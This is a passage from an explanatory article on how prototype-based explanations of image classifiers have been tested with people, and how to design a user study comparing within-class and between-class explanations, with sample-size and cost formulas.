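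Examples don't always lead to over-reliance. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations that listed important features increased over-reliance and did not improve people's decisions. Explanations with examples led to better decisions than feature lists did, and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. This doesn't contradict the results for misread digits, since the tasks and examples differed.

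### What recent studies have tested

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether people can read prototypes, and seldom whether people make better decisions with them. *DisParQ* (2026) has one of the better reading tests. Participants saw a prototype and a new image with four lettered regions, and had to pick the region where the model located the prototype. The model had identified all four regions, so people couldn't succeed just by choosing the object over the background. Three groups of 40 people each answered 21 such questions and rated the consistency of 21 prototypes. On a varied collection of images, participants gave all three methods similarly low consistency ratings.

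*ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures of prototypes without using the training data, comes closer to a between-class test. Participants chose which of two explanations matched an image better, one from the classes that the image activated most and one from random classes. The results suggest that the explanations carry some information about the class, but random classes are easy to rule out. The test would be much more informative if the alternative explanation came from the runner-up class.

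Borycki and colleagues used the two most probable classes when they tested EPIC, and people told the two apart more often than they would have by chance. People also tended to trust EPIC's explanations of correct predictions and had trouble spotting wrong predictions, much as in HIVE.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied a program that drives a car in a simple racing game. The "classes" are the program's actions, such as turning left. One group of 25 people saw prototypes of each action, and another group of 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures, including in unfamiliar situations, without making them more confident overall. This is encouraging because people gained knowledge and not just trust. The groups were small, though, and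 because the study compared prototypes only with no explanation, it can't show whether a contrast between actions would have helped more.

Le and colleagues found only two prototype studies in medical imaging that tested the explanations with people. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with its explanations as well. Because the explanations always came last, practice could account for part of any change.

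None of these recent studies uses the same classifier to compare within-class explanations, between-class explanations, both together, and no explanation, so anyone who needs to know which to show people will have to run that comparison.

### A study for one's own classifier

The removal tests should come first, because there is little point in measuring how well people understand a false explanation. The next step is to collect similar numbers of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly, since a random sample from an accurate classifier would contain too few mistakes to show over-reliance. The wrong predictions should include some where the true class was the runner-up and some where it wasn't, because a contrast with the runner-up shows people the true class only in the first case.

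Each participant sees a photograph, the predicted class and the name of one rival class, along with one of these explanations:

| Condition | What the participant also sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Support only | The four prototypes that add most to the predicted class's logit |
| Contrast only | The four prototypes that change the margin most, each marked with the class it favours |
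| Both | The two strongest prototypes of each kind, with no repeats |

Every condition should name the rival class, because otherwise the contrast might help only by mentioning an alternative. Nguyen and colleagues' result leaves that possibility open. Showing the same number of pictures in every condition prevents the "both" condition from doing better just because it contains more. A useful fifth condition shows prototypes taken from a different photograph with the same predicted label. If people trust these just as much, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

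The main task is to accept or reject the label, because that is what most users have to do. A few other questions can show what people learned:

- Which of the two classes is correct? The contrast should help most here.
- How many of the images that the classifier calls "crow" have this feature, and if an image has it, how likely is the classifier to say "crow"? These questions correspond to category validity and cue validity, so support should help with the first and contrast with the second.
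- What will the classifier say about this new photograph, now that the explanation is gone?
- What will it say if we paint the shoulder white?

Nauta and Seifert call the last two forward and counterfactual simulation. In the version they describe, people keep the explanation while they predict the output for a new input. Removing the explanation before they predict is a stricter test, and it prevents the explanation from revealing the answer. They also cite a study of text and tables in which prototypes helped people predict how a model would respond to a changed input, but those prototypes were whole examples, not image parts.

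Confidence and preference are also worth recording, preferably after the other questions, but they shouldn't be used to choose the best explanation. The results from the students who learned the painters' styles are a good reason not to rely on them. In HIVE, people's ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their scores.

The choice of participants depends on who will use the classifier. For a general test, it makes sense to replace the class names with letters and pick classes that few people know, because many people can already tell crows from magpies. For a hospital's classifier, the participants should be its doctors, and they should see the real names, because they will draw on their medical knowledge when they use the explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which compares six kinds of explanation for a refused loan,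 argues that explanations should suit users' characteristics and level of understanding. So it's worth reporting results separately for beginners and experts.

Such a study needs more people than most of the studies above had. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' mean scores, each group needs roughly 16s²/d² people, where s is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. In HIVE's distinction task with ProtoPNet, s was about 30 percentage points, so detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 144 people per group, or 576 for four groups. A study with 50 people per group is likely to detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Giving each person more photographs lowers s, so fewer people are needed.

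A hospital won't find 576 doctors, so it can instead show every doctor all four conditions, with different photographs in each, and vary the order between doctors so that practice doesn't favour any one condition. However, a doctor who has just seen several contrasts may keep thinking about rival classes when the display no longer mentions their features. Comparing only the first condition each doctor saw gives a rough check on this, or a very rough one if there are few doctors.

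The analysis should report the share of right labels accepted and the share of wrong labels rejected separately for each condition. Putting both into the formula above, with the classifier's real error rate, gives the share of correct decisions to expect in use. If accepting a wrong label is k times as costly as rejecting a right one, the expected cost per prediction is

(1 − e) × (right labels rejected) + k × e × (wrong labels accepted)

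The people who will bear the consequences should choose k before anyone sees the results, because k can determine which explanation ranks best.
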